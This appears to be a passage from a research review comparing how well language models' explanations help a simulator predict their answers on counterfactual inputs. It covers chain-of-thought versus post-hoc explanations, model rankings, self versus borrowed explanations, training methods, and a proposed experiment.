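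### Chain-of-thought against post-hoc explanations

Chen and colleagues found little difference between reasoning written before an answer and justifications written afterwards, though they had expected the former to reveal more. Averaged over both models, post-hoc explanations are 1.2 points more precise on StrategyQA, and chain-of-thought is 1.3 points more precise on the preference task. The text and table of their 2023 version give these two results in opposite directions, so one of them must be mislabeled, but in both the order changes between the tasks.

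Differences this small could come from slightly easier questions for one type of explanation, or from the switch from human simulators on StrategyQA to GPT-4 on the preference task.

On StrategyQA, Hong and Roth found that post-hoc explanations scored slightly higher than chain-of-thought on average, by 1.3 points with the weaker judge and 0.7 with the stronger. The order again varied with the counterfactuals. With the stronger judge, GPT-4's post-hoc explanations gained 18.5 points on questions GPT-4 had written, compared with 14.9 for its chain-of-thought. On the scalar questions, which swap a word such as "all" for "some", chain-of-thought gained 23.4 points and post-hoc explanations 20.8.

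Even the scalar result is doubtful evidence in favor of chain-of-thought. Accuracy with explanations was only 56.3% for chain-of-thought, against 76.1% for post-hoc explanations. Before seeing any explanation, the judge had attempted 39% of the questions in the chain-of-thought condition and 65% in the post-hoc condition, so chain-of-thought started from a much lower baseline. A model that reasons first may also reach a different answer, which makes comparing the two types of explanation less clean than comparing two explanations of the same answer.

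The picture changes completely in Hong and Roth's later test with SQuAD 2.0, the dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Chain-of-thought raised the share of exactly predicted answers by 18 to 24 points, depending on the model, and post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. It would be wrong to credit the new counterfactuals with this whole difference, because nearly everything else changed as well:

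| | StrategyQA test | SQuAD test |
|---|---|---|
| Explained models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B | Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Simulator | GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini, with DeepSeek-R1 as a check |
| Answers to predict | "Yes" or "no" | A phrase, or that the passage has no answer |
| Source of knowledge | The model's memory | A passage |
| Follow-up questions | Written or edited for the test | Drawn from existing questions on the same passage |

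The passage is probably the most important of these, because the simulator seems to have received only the parts of it that the explanation repeated. Hong and Roth's tests with other texts about Llama 3 8B's answers support this interpretation. In one test, they gave the simulator the sentence from the passage that most influenced the answer, according to a program that altered parts of the passage and measured the effect. That sentence raised exact predictions by 16.9 points, while Llama's own post-hoc explanations raised them by 3.2. Even a random sentence from the passage did slightly better than those explanations. When another model condensed the program's findings into one fluent sentence, the gain was only 1.7 points. The post-hoc prompt asked for a concise justification, which leaves little room to repeat the passage.

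A result from the tables of patients and employees supports the same conclusion. Simulators saw the full description of each person whether or not they also saw an explanation, so a longer text could not help by supplying missing facts. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues compared the explanation in the model's response with the private reasoning that preceded it. The reasoning averaged 722 words, over five times the length of the explanation, but consistently produced a lower NSG.

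However, some evidence suggests that chain-of-thought on SQuAD may offer more than a copy of the passage. Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each explained model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training data. The smaller model had the passage when it answered the follow-up questions, and only chain-of-thought explanations consistently improved its imitation. But learning from many explanations is a different task from reading one, and this result can't show how much of the 24-point gain would remain if the simulator had the passage.

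### Rankings of models

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both of Chen and colleagues' tasks, by 5.5 and 6.5 points, even though the two tasks used different counterfactuals and different simulators. GPT-4's lead on the preference task may be inflated, because GPT-4 was also the simulator there.

Eight of the 18 models in Mayne and colleagues' study have an NSG between 33.7% and 36.5%, each with a margin of error of about two to three points, so almost any change to the test could reorder them. The order within the Qwen 3 family is firmer because NSG rises with each increase in model size, from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest.

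Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B belong to the close group, with scores of 35.6% and 34.9% in the main results. On the questions about social stereotypes, they scored 9.4% and 2.9%, which makes Qwen's score more than three times Gemma's. An experimenter would judge the two models equal from the main results alone but Qwen clearly better from the stereotype questions alone.

The self-driving car dilemmas overturn part of the ranking. Gemma 3 4B has the highest NSG of all 18 models on the combined data, but on the dilemmas its explanations misled the simulators, as did those of every other Gemma 3 model. The two smallest Qwen models also had negative scores there, while the other 12 models averaged more than 6%. Gemma 3 4B would therefore be a poor choice for moral dilemmas despite its overall score. As with the stereotype questions, the subject changed along with the counterfactuals, so the counterfactuals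 may not be the reason the ranking changed.

A ranking can also change while the counterfactuals stay the same. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen 3 family with a baseline in which simulators saw only the counterfactual question, without the explained model's original answer. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from last place in its family to first.

This happens because Qwen3-0.6B gives nearly the same answer to everything. Suppose it answers "yes" for 95 of 100 patients, while a simulator that knows nothing about the model's behavior judges each patient sensibly and says "yes" for 50. The simulator will match the model only about half the time. If it sees the model's original answer, which is usually "yes", it can guess "yes" more often, and its accuracy can rise steeply. Under the new baseline, the explanation gets credit for this improvement, although the original answer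 alone would have produced most of it. The standard baseline is better for judging explanations because the simulator sees the original answer both with and without the explanation.

### A model's own explanation against another's

The most stable order in these studies is between a model's own explanation and one borrowed from another model. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between families, they excluded simulators from the family that had written the explanation, in case models find their relatives easier to understand. The averages for the top three models in each family were:

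| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude from this that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Access to the private reasoning that led to the answer could explain part of the advantage, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and still had a small advantage. The result also held when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 exchanged explanations at four levels of reasoning effort, from none to high.

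In the table, the model families rank in almost the same order by NSG whether they explain themselves or others explain them, with only GPT-5 and Gemma 3 trading places. So the ranking seems to depend largely on how easy a model's answers are to explain, and less on how well the model explains them. Ranking the families by their advantage instead would move Gemma 3 from second place to last.

The advantage was 4.6 points on the breast cancer data, 4.0 on both the heart disease and income data, and 0.9 on the dilemmas. That is a large proportional change, but the order stayed the same.

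It also stayed the same on SQuAD, which had a different task and source of counterfactuals. Hong and Roth found that each of the three models' own chain-of-thought helped predict that model better than another model's did, but Llama's own reasoning was only 1.2 points better than Qwen's for predicting Llama.

### Rankings of training methods

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps a simulator. When a model's reasoning led the simulator to a wrong prediction, the same model rewrote the reasoning until the prediction was right. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failures less likely.

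Hase and Potts's 35-point gain with planted cues is in G-mean, although their abstract calls it accuracy, while their 2-point gain with machine-written counterfactuals is in accuracy. Both experiments started from benchmark questions, although Karvonen and colleagues describe the contrast as one between hints and ordinary benchmark questions. The experiments also used the same four datasets, explained model and simulator, so comparing them is a better test of the counterfactuals than most comparisons between studies. However, Hase and Potts trained a separate model for each kind of counterfactual and sampled more reasoning per question for the machine-written kind.

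With planted cues, the trained model beat the untrained one on all four datasets, by 31 to 48 points of G-mean. With machine-written counterfactuals, only part of the 2-point gain came from better reasoning. On the dataset about logical relations between sentences, reading the reasoning raised accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 after. On questions about justice, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 3 after. On two other datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, even for a simulator that didn't read the reasoning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, predictions didn't improve.

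So the trained model never falls behind, but its large lead shrinks to almost nothing. A slight change to the cues can have a similar effect. Most cues, such as the note about the professor, favor an answer. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B and tested it on such cues, G-mean rose from 34% to 72%. With cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Training thus reversed which kind of cue the model's reasoning was more informative about, from cues against an answer to cues in favor of one.

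The ranking of training methods is even less certain to hold. On planted cues that were absent from training, rewriting the reasoning reached a G-mean of 81%, while reinforcement learning without rewriting leveled off at about 67%. This lead could well be smaller with machine-written counterfactuals. Rewriting succeeded nearly every time with planted cues, where the model only had to admit that the cue had influenced it. With machine-written counterfactuals, it succeeded at most 70% to 80% of the time, and Hase and Potts had to combine it with reinforcement learning.

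They also saw no transfer between the two kinds of counterfactual, so training a model on planted cues didn't improve its explanations on machine-written counterfactuals. Karvonen and colleagues did see transfer in models they trained to predict the effects of varied edits to real conversations. Two of these models also became much better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer. Improvements from varied training data may therefore carry over to other kinds of counterfactual, at least when the model only has to answer "yes" or "no".

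### An experiment that would isolate the generator

The best evidence on agreement across counterfactual sets is the W of 0.2 to 0.6 from StrategyQA, but it covers only three explained models and can't separate the effect of the counterfactuals from noise. An experiment on the tables used by Mayne and colleagues could cover more models and separate that effect from noise.

The experimenter would keep the 18 models' original answers and explanations and produce four new sets of counterfactuals for the same records. The first set would contain sampled neighbors, the second edits to a single concept, and the third edits by a language model that hadn't seen any explanation. For the fourth, a language model would write counterfactuals from every model's explanations, and the experimenter would pool them. All 18 models would answer every counterfactual in the four sets, and the same simulators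 would predict the answers with and without explanations. The experimenter would then rank the models by NSG on each set.

A low W across the four rankings would not show that the generators caused the disagreement, because eight of the models are nearly tied and could swap places by chance. The experimenter should also split each generator's set in half at random and compare the rankings from the two halves. Random rankings give a higher W when there are fewer of them, so the comparison should use average correlations. If halves from the same generator correlate at 0.8 and halves from different generators at 0.75, changing the generator mostly raises or lowers the scores together, with little effect on the order. If the correlation between different generators is 0.3 instead, the order depends on the generator.

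Flip rates would probably differ between the four sets, and this could change the ranking of the models even if the content of the counterfactuals made no difference. To check, the experimenter could repeat the analysis on subsets chosen so that each model's flip rate is the same for every generator. These subsets would differ between models, so this analysis should supplement the one on the shared sets.
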